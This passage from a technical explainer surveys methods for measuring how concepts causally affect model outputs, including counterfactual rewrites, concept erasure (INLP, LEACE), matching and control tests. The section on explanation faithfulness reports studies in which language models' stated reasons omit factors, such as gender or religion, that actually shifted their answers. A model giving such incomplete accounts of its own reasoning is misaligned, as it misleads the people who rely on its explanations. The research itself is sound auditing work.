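Gat and colleagues demonstrate this with a patient who reports a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. In their graph, coughing can cause a sore throat, while the loss of taste shares a cause with the cough. For the direct effect, they asked GPT-4 to make the cough weaker and keep both other symptoms fixed, and it rewrote only the sentences about the cough. For the total effect, they asked it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and told it that a cough could affect the throat. One of the texts it wrote still described painful swallowing, while another described only a slightly sore throat.

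This variation is appropriate, because a milder cough does not always mean a milder sore throat. But the language model now determines how often the mediator changes, and this frequency may be wrong. In the hiring example, changing gender from female to male should raise the share of applicants with a degree by 20 percentage points. If a language model's rewrites of the CVs raise it by only 5 points, the estimated total effect will be 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 instead of 0.10. If they raise it by 40 points, the estimate will be 0.20. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the rewrites by how likely each value of the mediator should be, but they leave this to future work.

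They also recommend making several rewrites of each text and averaging the results. This reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, but it can't remove an error that the language model makes every time. For example, if the language model always turns a clumsy review into polished prose, the explained model's output may change because of the polish.

Gat and colleagues found that a small model trained on pairs of reviews and human edits did better than prompting ChatGPT. But training it requires many human edits, which are expensive to collect.

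Thousands of rewritten texts are hard to inspect by hand, so researchers automate part of the check. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a short text about eating a papaya, with softness and colour as its concepts. A language model rewrites the text to change the softness, giving "a bright orange, firm papaya". The model then labels both concepts in the new text, which is accepted only if the softness has changed as intended and the colour has stayed the same.

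An automatic check of this kind catches obvious failures, but a model that checks its own rewrites may repeat its mistakes, so people should still read a sample. The rule for rejecting texts also has to match the effect being measured. Rejecting every text in which another concept changed is right for a direct effect, but for a total effect it would discard the texts in which a mediator changed in response to the concept.

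### Adding a causal model of the concepts

Bjøru and colleagues do not leave it to a generator to decide how mediators respond. Their framework has three parts:

- A causal model of the named concepts, which gives the probability that changing one concept changes others.
- A mapping that turns a set of concepts, together with everything unnamed, into an input.
- The model to be explained, which turns the input into a prediction.

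Their score is the probability of sufficiency. For a concept $z_i$ with current value $a$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$ with current value $y$, it is the probability that setting the concept to $a'$ would change the prediction to $y'$:

$$P(\hat{y}_{do(z_i = a')} = y' \mid z_i = a,\ \hat{y} = y)$$

For grey hair, the probability of sufficiency is how often adding grey hair would change the label to old, among people without grey hair whom the classifier labels young. Unlike in CaCE, changes in opposite directions do not cancel in this score. Suppose hats turned 10% of "young" labels into "old" and 10% of "old" labels into "young", with equally many people in each group. The average effect on the label would be zero, while both probabilities of sufficiency would be 0.10.

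In one example from their CelebA experiment, the classifier correctly labels a woman in a photograph as young, and the aim is to find the probability that it would label her old if she were old. In the causal model, ageing can bring grey hair, glasses, both or neither, so the translator makes an aged version of the photograph for each case. The classifier labels the version with neither as young and the other three as old. The probability that it would label her old is therefore the probability that ageing would give her grey hair, glasses or both, which the causal model puts at 0.121.

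If one ignores the causal model and changes only her age, the measured effect is 0. As in the hiring example, but now in a real classifier, age has no direct effect on the label for this photograph, though its total effect is not zero.

The 0.121 also depends on who is in the dataset. Few celebrities have grey hair, and the causal model implies only about a 7% chance that a woman like her would go grey. A causal model of the general population would give a higher value for the same classifier and photograph.

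Across all the photographs, the mediators mattered less. Ageing changed the label from young to old with a probability of 0.972, or 0.966 if one treats the concepts as independent. The classifier evidently labels most aged faces old even without grey hair or glasses.

The difference was larger for a second classifier, which labels people as attractive or unattractive. Among young women without make-up whom it had labelled unattractive, adding make-up changed the label with a probability of 0.410. Treating the concepts as independent gave a lower probability, 0.353, because it ignores the assumption in the causal model that make-up can make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched.

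The scores can also differ between groups. Grey hair changed the label from young to old for 58% of men but only 18% of women, a difference that the overall figure of 0.318 does not show.

### What the causal model has to assume

Calculating an individual's total effect takes more than a causal graph and the right percentages. For a woman without a degree in the hiring example, the effect also depends on whether she would have one if she were a man. Out of every 100 women, 50 have a degree, compared with 70 out of every 100 men. If every woman with a degree would still have one as a man, 20 of the 50 women without one would gain one. A degree adds 0.5 to the score, so the expected effect for a woman without one is 0.5 × 20/50 = 0.20.

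But the same percentages would arise if all 50 women without a degree gained one and 30 of the women with a degree lost theirs. The effect for a woman without a degree would then be 0.50. The average effect over all women is 0.10 in both cases, and we can't distinguish the two cases from data on men's and women's education, however much we have.

Bjøru and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They can add assumptions until only one answer remains, for instance that nobody has grey hair when young and loses it when old. Or they can compute the range of answers that fit the data and the graph. For the woman in the photograph, this range is only 0.121 to 0.138, so the extra assumptions hardly matter. They warn that the range can be as wide as 0 to 1 for people with unusual combinations of concepts.

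The graph can also be wrong. They learned their graph partly from the data and used a language model to choose the direction of the arrows. One arrow runs from gender to smiling. This may be a reasonable shorthand if social expectations lead women to smile more, but not if the correlation comes only from how the photographs were chosen.

The framework's assumption that the named concepts are independent of everything unnamed is also hard to meet. In the experiment, the unnamed part is the original photograph, which contains the old values of the concepts. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this violates the assumption. They rely on the translator to replace all traces of the old values, and they checked this only by looking at the pictures.

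Leaving out an important concept can create a false effect. If two concepts are correlated in the photographs and only one is named, the translator may learn to change both under that name. The risk is greatest when the classifier and the translator learn from the same data, as they did here, because both can then pick up the same accidental correlation. A longer list of concepts reduces this risk but adds more causal arrows to specify correctly.

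### Comparing effects with a language model's explanations

Counterfactual inputs can test whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are accurate. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

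To do this systematically, they proceed as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests other values for them.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question with one concept replaced or removed and everything else unchanged.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. For each concept, they calculate how much the answers change.
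5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and determines how often they give the concept as a reason.
6. They correlate the two numbers across the concepts in the question. A correlation near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter.

The effect in step 4 is an average over the set $A$ of alternative values $c'$ for the concept:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{c' \in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

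$P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of answers to question $x$, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the rewritten question. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For the nursing question, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The divergence is never negative, so it shows that gender affects the answers but not whom the effect favours.

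Fifty answers per version give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset. They assume that concepts of the same kind, such as those about social identity, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction.

They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table shows the correlations, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

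| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to establish that GPT-3.5 gives more accurate explanations than the two newer models. The individual questions are more informative. One describes a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asks who was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o chose the woman in 8% of its responses and usually declined to choose. When the question did not mention race or gender, GPT-4o chose the person asking about prices 95% of the time. Its explanations never gave social identity as a reason. Matton and colleagues attribute such cases to safety training that teaches models to avoid choosing when a question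 mentions social groups.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32, but none of the model's explanations cited it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

As a check, Matton and colleagues looked at five stereotype questions with a clear answer in the text, where they expected the explanations to be accurate. All three models scored 0.95.

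A high correlation can be misleading because it ignores the size of the effects. In one question, GPT-4o was asked which of two people in an office is productive. None of the three concepts had an effect above 0.03, yet every explanation cited what the two people were doing, and the question still received a score of 0.80. The effects themselves are therefore worth reading alongside the correlation.

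Matton and colleagues report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several at once. For example, deleting someone's gender from a question may not change the model's answer if the person's first name still reveals their gender.

### Searching for concepts that explanations leave out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) searches for such hidden influences on a larger scale, in seven language models' decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 of the inputs and proposes concepts that might affect the decisions. For each concept, it writes one version of an application that strengthens the concept and one that removes it. Another language model discards concepts whose edits also change something else.

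The team then counts the pairs in which the decision differs. If a concept has no effect, random variation should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The team uses McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. A concept counts as a hidden influence if the test finds a significant imbalance and the concept appears as a stated reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

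In the loan task, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points across 2,500 applications. The model cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In the hiring task, the hidden effects of gender and race were between 2.7 and 5.1 points, and all favoured women or Black applicants. The pipeline also found influences that nobody had specified in advance, including fluency in Spanish.

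Only 67% of the estimated effects had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The team also stopped testing early when the evidence was strong, which tends to exaggerate effect sizes.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of edit. The pipeline changed gender by swapping pronouns, changing a first name from "Neil" to "Neila", or adding a phrase such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, the hidden effect of gender ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points in some versions, while in others the model cited gender too often for the effect to count as hidden. Anyone who reports "the effect of gender" should therefore say what they changed in the text.

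A concept missing from the list of hidden influences may still have an effect. In 83% of the cases without a reported effect, the pipeline had excluded the concept because the model openly cited it. McNemar's test can also miss effects that cancel out, for example if a doctorate helped applicants for research jobs and hurt equally many applicants for office jobs. The measure used by Matton and colleagues would detect both changes, because it treats each question separately and ignores the direction of the change.

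## Measuring the effect from existing data or by erasing the concept

Researchers can't always make good counterfactual inputs. For example, a hospital may share only a network's activations for its X-rays, and a doctor's note is hard to rewrite in another style without changing its content. In such cases, researchers can compare existing inputs or remove the concept from the model's activations.

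### Comparing inputs that agree on the other concepts

Take 1,000 photographs from the bicycle example, where the observational difference (ConExp) for "car" was 0.64:

| | With a car | Without a car | Average output with a car | Average output without a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bicycle** | 450 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **No bicycle** | 50 | 450 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Within each row, cars make no difference to the output. Adjustment averages these within-group differences, weighting each group by its share of all the photographs:

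$$\sum_b P(B = b)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid C = 1, B = b] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid C = 0, B = b]\big)$$

Here $C$ is the car and $B$ is the bicycle. Both differences are 0, so the estimate is 0, which equals the true causal concept effect (CaCE).

The adjusted difference equals CaCE only if the groups account for every confounder. For a total effect, the grouping must also leave out mediators. With many concepts, most groups become too small to compare, so analysts usually regress the output on all the concepts instead. The regression compensates for the small groups by assuming a form for the effects, most often that they add up.

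Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that every group must contain inputs both with and without the concept. Suppose every photograph contained either both a car and a bicycle or neither, and the classifier output 0.9 for photographs with both and 0.1 for the rest. These data would be fitted exactly by an effect of 0.8 for bicycles and 0 for cars, 0 for bicycles and 0.8 for cars, or 0.4 for each. Software may still return an estimate. Ridge regression, for example, would give each concept about 0.4 whichever concepts the classifier uses, because it penalises large coefficients and so splits the effect evenly.

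Weak overlap makes the estimate imprecise. If bicycles appeared in 99% of the photographs with cars and 1% of the rest, only 5 of the 500 car photographs would lack a bicycle. The standard error of the adjusted difference would be about five times as large as with 250 photographs in each cell of the table.

Real data can be nearly this lopsided. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A chest tube is a common treatment for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images that show a chest tube, only 170 show no pneumothorax, so any estimate of the tube's effect in images without a pneumothorax depends on those 170.

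If nobody has labelled the bicycles, all the photographs form a single group and the estimate is 0.64 again. If the bicycle label is wrong for a random 10% of photographs, the adjusted difference is 0.39, so labels that are 90% accurate remove less than half of the false effect. The adjustment is incomplete because, among photographs labelled "bicycle", 99% of those with a car really contain a bicycle, compared with 50% of those without a car.

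### Stand-ins for unlabelled concepts

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to correct for concepts that nobody has labelled. Their method assumes that a network's encoding of the input contains the missing information:

1. Encode each input as a list of numbers. For the language model BERT, they use the final activations at a special token that summarises the text.
2. Use the labelled concepts to predict these numbers by linear regression, and keep only what the regression fails to predict. The leftovers are the stand-ins, which the paper calls pseudo-concepts.
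3. Fit a linear model that predicts the explained model's output from the labelled concepts and the stand-ins together.
4. To estimate an effect, change one concept's value in this linear model and subtract the explained model's output on the original input.

If $C$ is the table of labelled concepts and $H$ the table of encodings, step 2 is

$$C_{\text{pseudo}} = (I - P)H, \qquad P = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

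This makes the stand-ins uncorrelated with every labelled concept. The method also assumes that the explained model's raw scores are a linear function of the complete set of concepts. The user has to choose the number of stand-ins.

Gao and Chen tested the method on CEBaB, the restaurant reviews with human edits, by hiding some of the four concepts. With two hidden, the average distance between the estimated and measured individual effects on a BERT classifier was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a similar model without stand-ins. For the language model Llama 3, the average distance was 0.82 with stand-ins and 0.95 without. They had no other dataset with suitable counterfactuals.

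It is doubtful that the improvement comes from removing confounding. In a least-squares regression, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves the existing coefficients unchanged. Suppose only cars are labelled and the encoding contains the bicycle. The stand-in is then bicycle − 0.1 − 0.8 × car, and the fitted model is

$$\text{output} = 0.18 + 0.64 \times \text{car} + 0.8 \times \text{stand-in}$$

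This predicts every output exactly. For a photograph with both objects, it gives 0.18 + 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.90. But the coefficient for "car" is still 0.64. Gao and Chen present such coefficients as a global explanation of the model, and in this example that explanation would be wrong.

For individual effects, the result depends on what happens to the stand-in when the car is removed. If it stays at 0.1, the estimated effect is again 0.64 in size. Recomputing it from the unchanged encoding raises it to 0.9 and correctly gives an effect of 0. But recomputing can also give an effect of 0 for concepts the model does use. When the encoding alone determines the output, keeping it fixed leaves no effect to attribute to any concept. The stand-ins may have helped in the tests mainly because they predict the original outputs better, which reduces the error in the subtraction in step 4.

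### Matching

Matching uses a similar real input in place of the missing counterfactual. To estimate the effect of friendly service on a review's predicted rating, one takes a review that complains about the service, finds the most similar review that praises it, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two. Averaging these differences over many pairs gives an estimate of CaCE.

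The estimate depends on what "similar" means. If we match photographs only by brightness, and brightness is unrelated to bicycles, 90% of the car photographs but only 10% of their matches will contain a bicycle, and the estimate is 0.64. If we require that matched photographs either both contain a bicycle or both lack one, the estimate is 0.

Toker and colleagues compared five measures of similarity for text, and Wu, D’Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, used a further version that relies on existing concept labels. The measures hold different things fixed:

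| How the search defines similarity | What stays roughly the same | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels for all other concepts | The labelled concepts, including any mediators | Unlabelled confounders |
| Same predicted values for all other concepts | The same, as far as the predictions are right | Errors in the predictions |
| Similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | The same, but near misses count as matches | The probabilities may be poorly calibrated |
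| Similar embeddings from a general language model | Topic, wording and style | A confounder may have little influence on the embedding |
| Similar embeddings from a model trained to predict the label | Whatever helps to predict the label | The match may agree too closely on the outcome |

Toker and colleagues tested two kinds of general embedding. Embeddings from a model trained on the label worked best, probably because such a model gives more weight to the features that matter for the task.

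Matching inputs by the explained model's own output would be an extreme case of the risk in the last row. Every pair would have nearly equal outputs, so every concept would seem to have almost no effect. Matching by an embedding from a model trained on the same label could cause a milder version of this problem. If a car raises the output for a photograph, the nearest neighbour without a car might contain something else that raises it by the same amount.

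Poor overlap is less obvious in matching than in adjustment, because a search always returns a nearest neighbour, however different it is. Researchers can set a maximum distance for matches and report how many inputs have no match within it. The estimate then applies only to the matched inputs.

Wu and colleagues use matches to train a second network, a causal proxy model. It learns to reproduce the explained model's output on ordinary reviews. It also receives each review with an added token that means, for instance, "make the food negative", and learns to predict the explained model's output on the matched review. After training, it can estimate individual effects for new reviews without searching for a match. Instead of adding a token, another version replaces some of the proxy's activations with those from a review that has the desired value. People can also create the training pairs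 by editing reviews. If the pairs are confounded, the proxy learns the confounded effects.

### Amnesic probing

Another approach erases the concept from the network's activations instead of changing the input. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reason in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property, removing that property should make the model perform worse.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) erases a property from a layer by training a linear probe to detect it and removing the directions that the probe relies on. It repeats this with a new probe trained on what remains, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the property's most common value. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

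They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 dimensions. When the words of a sentence were visible, BERT identified about 94% of them correctly. As a control, they also removed an equal number of random directions.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
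| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more damage than the random control. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed nearly the whole layer.

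Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether erasing a property also removed unrelated information. They gave the network the correct value of the erased property as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other useful information. Full recovery does not prove that nothing else was lost, because, as they acknowledge, the retrained step may have learned to compensate for other losses.

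### LEACE

INLP removes many directions because each probe finds only part of what is there. *LEACE* avoids this by using an exact condition for successful linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. Their method makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that meets this condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

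$$r(x) = x - \frac{w^\top (x - \mu)}{w^\top \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, and $\delta$ the difference between the averages with and without the concept. In the earlier terms, $w$ is a filter and $\delta$ a pattern. The formula reads the concept's strength with the filter and subtracts that amount of the pattern.

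When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from a layer and INLP removed 360. The two methods also gave different results for where the property matters. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models, one layer after another. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that meets the same condition but does not account for correlations between features raised the error to 3.24, so using it alone would have made the effect of parts of speech look much larger.

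Erasure measures something slightly different from CaCE, because LEACE moves inputs with and without the concept to a common average. Suppose cars add 0.4 to a linear score and half the photographs contain a car. Erasure lowers the score by 0.2 for photographs with a car and raises it by 0.2 for the rest, so the average change is zero even though the model uses cars. Erasure studies therefore usually report accuracy, or the size of the change in each input's output.

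### When the erased concept is correlated with another

Even a minimal eraser can make an unused concept look important. In the earlier example of a layer with a car axis and a bicycle axis, the average activations were (1, 0.9) with cars and (0, 0.1) without. To make them equal, an eraser has to change the bicycle coordinate, which is the only one the classifier uses. LEACE has this effect on the classifier's output for "bicycle":

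| Photograph | Before | After erasing "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Car and bicycle | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Bicycle only | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Car only | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With the same small amount of noise in the activations as before, the classifier's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 80%. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier uses the concept of cars.

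Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that INLP has a related weakness. Even when a probe could detect the concept perfectly from the concept's own features, a probe trained to maximize the margin between the two groups will also use a second feature if that feature happens to separate the hardest examples correctly. Removing the probe's direction then damages the second feature and mixes it with the concept's own features.

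To test this, they trained classifiers that could not have learned to use a concept, because the concept had the same value in every training example. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unused concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing the concept should have left accuracy unchanged. But whenever the concept was correlated with the label in the data used for erasure, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

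Stopping erasure early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words and initially did not use sentence length, the concept being erased. When its accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25%, so partial erasure had made the classifier depend on length.

Random directions are a poor control for this kind of error. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 88 degrees from the bicycle axis, so removing it hardly affects the classifier. Erasing "car" would do much more damage than the control even though the classifier ignores cars. The control can show that the damage comes from more than the number of dimensions removed, but it can't show which of two correlated concepts was responsible.

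### Erasing a concept within groups

One remedy is to apply the idea behind adjustment to erasure. He and colleagues adapt LEACE to remove only the difference between inputs with and without the concept that share the same label. In the example, the average activations for bicycle photographs are (1, 1) with cars and (0, 1) without, a difference of (1, 0). The difference is the same for photographs without bicycles. Erasing it does not affect the bicycle coordinate, so the classifier's output stays the same.

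They also prove that one cannot have both kinds of erasure if the concept and the label are correlated and the label remains linearly detectable. Suppose cars make no difference to the average activations once we know whether there is a bicycle. Photographs with cars still contain bicycles more often, so the overall averages must differ by

$$\big[P(\text{bicycle} \mid \text{car}) - P(\text{bicycle} \mid \text{no car})\big] \times (\mu_{\text{bicycle}} - \mu_{\text{no bicycle}})$$

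A linear probe can therefore still detect cars better than chance after a successful within-group erasure. Checking whether the erasure worked requires testing the probe separately on photographs with bicycles and on photographs without them.

The conflict can be large, as the chest X-rays show. About 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one. He et al. erased the tube from a medical network's activations, then trained linear classifiers to detect a pneumothorax. They measured the probability that a classifier scores a random image with a pneumothorax above a random image without one, where guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the within-group version.

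LEACE also left some information about the tube. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube slightly better than chance, scoring 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnostic groups. The within-group version lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. Neither method prevents non-linear classifiers from detecting the tube. On new images, the best classifier given the diagnosis scored 0.77 after either method.

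He and colleagues wanted to protect patients' privacy, and they retrained the pneumothorax classifiers after erasure, so these figures don't measure how much an existing model uses the tube. But they show how much diagnostic information erasing "chest tube" can also remove. SPLINCE, an eraser that equalises the overall averages while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label, does not avoid the conflict. Linear classifiers retrained after SPLINCE scored within 0.009 of those retrained after LEACE.

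The problem is smaller when correlations are weak. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, most of them weakly correlated, the within-group version had a clear advantage only for the most strongly correlated third. The within-group version also needs examples of all four combinations of concept and label. In the chest data, each training set had only about 100 images showing a tube but no pneumothorax, from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. On new images from this group, a linear classifier detected the tube better after the within-group version (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

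### CausaLM and control concepts

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) instead retrains the language model that produces the activations. Suppose we want to know how much adjectives affect a classifier that judges whether a political article is positive or negative. Writers may choose harsher adjectives for some politicians, so erasing the adjectives could also erase information about which politician the article discusses. CausaLM therefore distinguishes the treated concept (the adjectives) from control concepts (here, the politician).

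The extra training has two aims. One part of the network tries to predict the treated concept from the activations, and the rest learns to make this prediction fail. At the same time, the network learns to keep the control concepts predictable. If $\phi$ produces the original activations and $\phi'$ the retrained ones, the effect is

$$\mathrm{TReATE} = \sum_k \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f_k(\phi(X))] - \mathbb{E}[f_k(\phi'(X))]\,\big|$$

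where $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Feder and colleagues report that INLP, which has no control concepts, tends to overestimate effects by comparison.

Forgetting one concept conflicts with remembering another when the two are strongly correlated. If a network must forget cars but remember bicycles, anyone can still guess from the bicycles whether there is a car, with 90% accuracy. Forcing that accuracy down to 50% would require damaging the information about bicycles. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training in general. In their tests, an adversarial method without control concepts failed to remove the unwanted concept fully and made a classifier that had ignored the concept begin to use it.

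Control concepts protect only what someone has labelled. If cars usually appear with exhaust haze and nobody has labelled the haze, training the network to remove information about cars can also remove information about the haze, and the measured effect of "car" will then include any effect of the haze. CausaLM also changes the network before the classifier learns its task, so an auditor can't apply it directly to a finished classifier's activations, as they can with LEACE.

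## Testing for confounding and for a zero effect

An estimate of a concept's effect from edited inputs, adjustment or erasure can be badly wrong without any obvious sign of error. The quickest check is to compare it with the raw observational difference (ConExp). A large gap between the two is the usual sign of confounding. In the bicycle example, ConExp for "car" is 0.64 and the adjusted difference is 0.

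The two scores must be on the same scale, so one can't subtract an effect from a TCAV score. To see whether a small gap is more than noise, one can resample the inputs with replacement many times, recompute both scores each time, and measure how much the gap varies.

The comparison can also reveal an effect that doesn't show up in the raw ConExp score. Suppose a hiring model adds 0.10 to an applicant's score for rowing and 0.50 for long work experience. If 40% of rowers and 60% of other applicants have long experience, ConExp for rowing is 0.10 + 0.50 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0, but comparing applicants with equal experience gives 0.10.

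A gap between the adjusted and unadjusted scores can come from a mediator as well as from confounding. If gender influences education, comparing men and women with the same education removes the part of gender's total effect on a hiring score that passes through education. The two scores alone can't show whether the adjustment removed confounding or a mediator's contribution.

Finding no gap is weak evidence against confounding, because two quite different methods can give the same wrong number. For example, adjusting without bicycle labels and using an image generator that adds bicycles along with cars could both reproduce the raw score.

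### Positive and negative controls

Another check is to score a concept whose effect is already known. Goyal and colleagues did this twice with the VAE they used to recolour handwritten digits.

The positive control used the digit itself as the concept. Changing the digit should change the classifier's output about as much as anything can. The average effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. If the classifier goes from being certain of a 3 to being certain of a 7, two of the ten probabilities change by 1 and the other eight stay at 0, so the average change is 2/10.

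For the negative control, they added a dummy concept to each image with probability 0.5, regardless of the digit. Its effect was 0.003. Their score for digits averages absolute changes, so random fluctuations can't cancel out. The 0.003 is therefore best read as the noise level. The true effects of colour on the same kind of images were at least 19 times as large.

A failed control is informative because we know what it should score. If the dummy had scored 0.05, the VAE would probably have been changing something else along with the dummy. If the digit had scored close to zero, the VAE would probably not have been changing the digits properly.

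Passing both controls proves much less, because ConExp would pass them too, even though it gives "car" a false score of 0.64. The dummy is independent of everything else in the images, so its ConExp is zero apart from sampling error, and the label's ConExp is large for any accurate classifier. The dummy doesn't test whether a method handles confounding, because its independence means it can't be confounded.

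A harder negative control is an unused concept that is correlated with a used one. For the bicycle classifier, one could proceed as follows:

1. Paste a small grey dot into the corner of randomly chosen photographs and confirm that the output does not change.
2. Build a scoring set in which 90% of the photographs with a bicycle have the dot, but only 10% of the others do.
3. Score the concept "dot" on this set.

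The true effect is still zero, but ConExp is 0.64. A method that returns zero here can deal with at least one known confounder. Rane and colleagues used the same idea in their microscope-lens experiment. A method that passes could still score "car" incorrectly, because a dot is much easier to remove cleanly than a car, and cars may have unlabelled confounders.

Positive controls can also be too easy to detect. The label usually has the strongest effect of any concept, so a method may detect that effect and still miss one of 0.05. A concept with a small known effect is a better test of whether a method produces false zeros.

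### Randomised networks and shuffled labels

One can also run the method on a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed to respond.

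The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, using random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations were correlated with the reviewer's sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations, but it wouldn't explain the probe's success, because even a random network preserves information about its input words.

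The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with randomised copies of it as well as with chance. The test applies the same method to each copy and counts how many score at least as high as the trained network. With $B$ copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. Randomising only part of the network, or using a partly trained version, can show where in the network and when in training the result arises.

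A confounded score can easily pass this test. A randomised copy of the bicycle classifier can't recognise bicycles, so its ConExp for "car" should be close to zero, far below 0.64. The test would correctly show that the score depends on what the network has learned, but the network has learned to recognise bicycles.

Shuffling the concept labels has a similar limitation. *ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for finding neurons that respond to particular concepts, uses this approach to test whether neurons and concepts are independent. Suppose we shuffle the car labels on 1,000 photographs from the bicycle example. ConExp is then typically within about 0.025 of zero, so the value of 0.64 with the original labels is plainly not due to chance. But shuffling also breaks the link between cars and bicycles, so we can't tell from the result which of them affects the model's output.

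The test is much more useful if we shuffle the car labels separately among photographs with bicycles and among those without, which preserves the correlation between cars and bicycles. Because the output depends only on the bicycle, ConExp remains exactly 0.64 after every shuffle. The observed 0.64 is what we would expect if cars were unrelated to the output once bicycles are accounted for. Like adjustment, this version of the test needs bicycle labels.

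### Random concepts for TCAV

In TCAV's own significance test, Kim and colleagues use new random photographs for each run but keep the same concept photographs, so a meaningless concept can pass.

Suppose someone picks 30 photographs at random and calls them a concept, and by chance they contain more bicycles than average, by one standard error. If each run compares them with 30 new random photographs and uses the difference of means as the concept vector, the vector will point towards bicycles in about 84% of runs. With the earlier bicycle classifier, TCAV is 1 in those runs and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.84. Over the usual 500 runs, that average is overwhelming evidence against the neutral value of 0.5.

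A stricter test replaces the concept with many random sets and runs the whole procedure on each. In this example, the random sets' average scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a real concept's average score would have to be below 0.025 or above 0.975 to count as significant at the 5% level.

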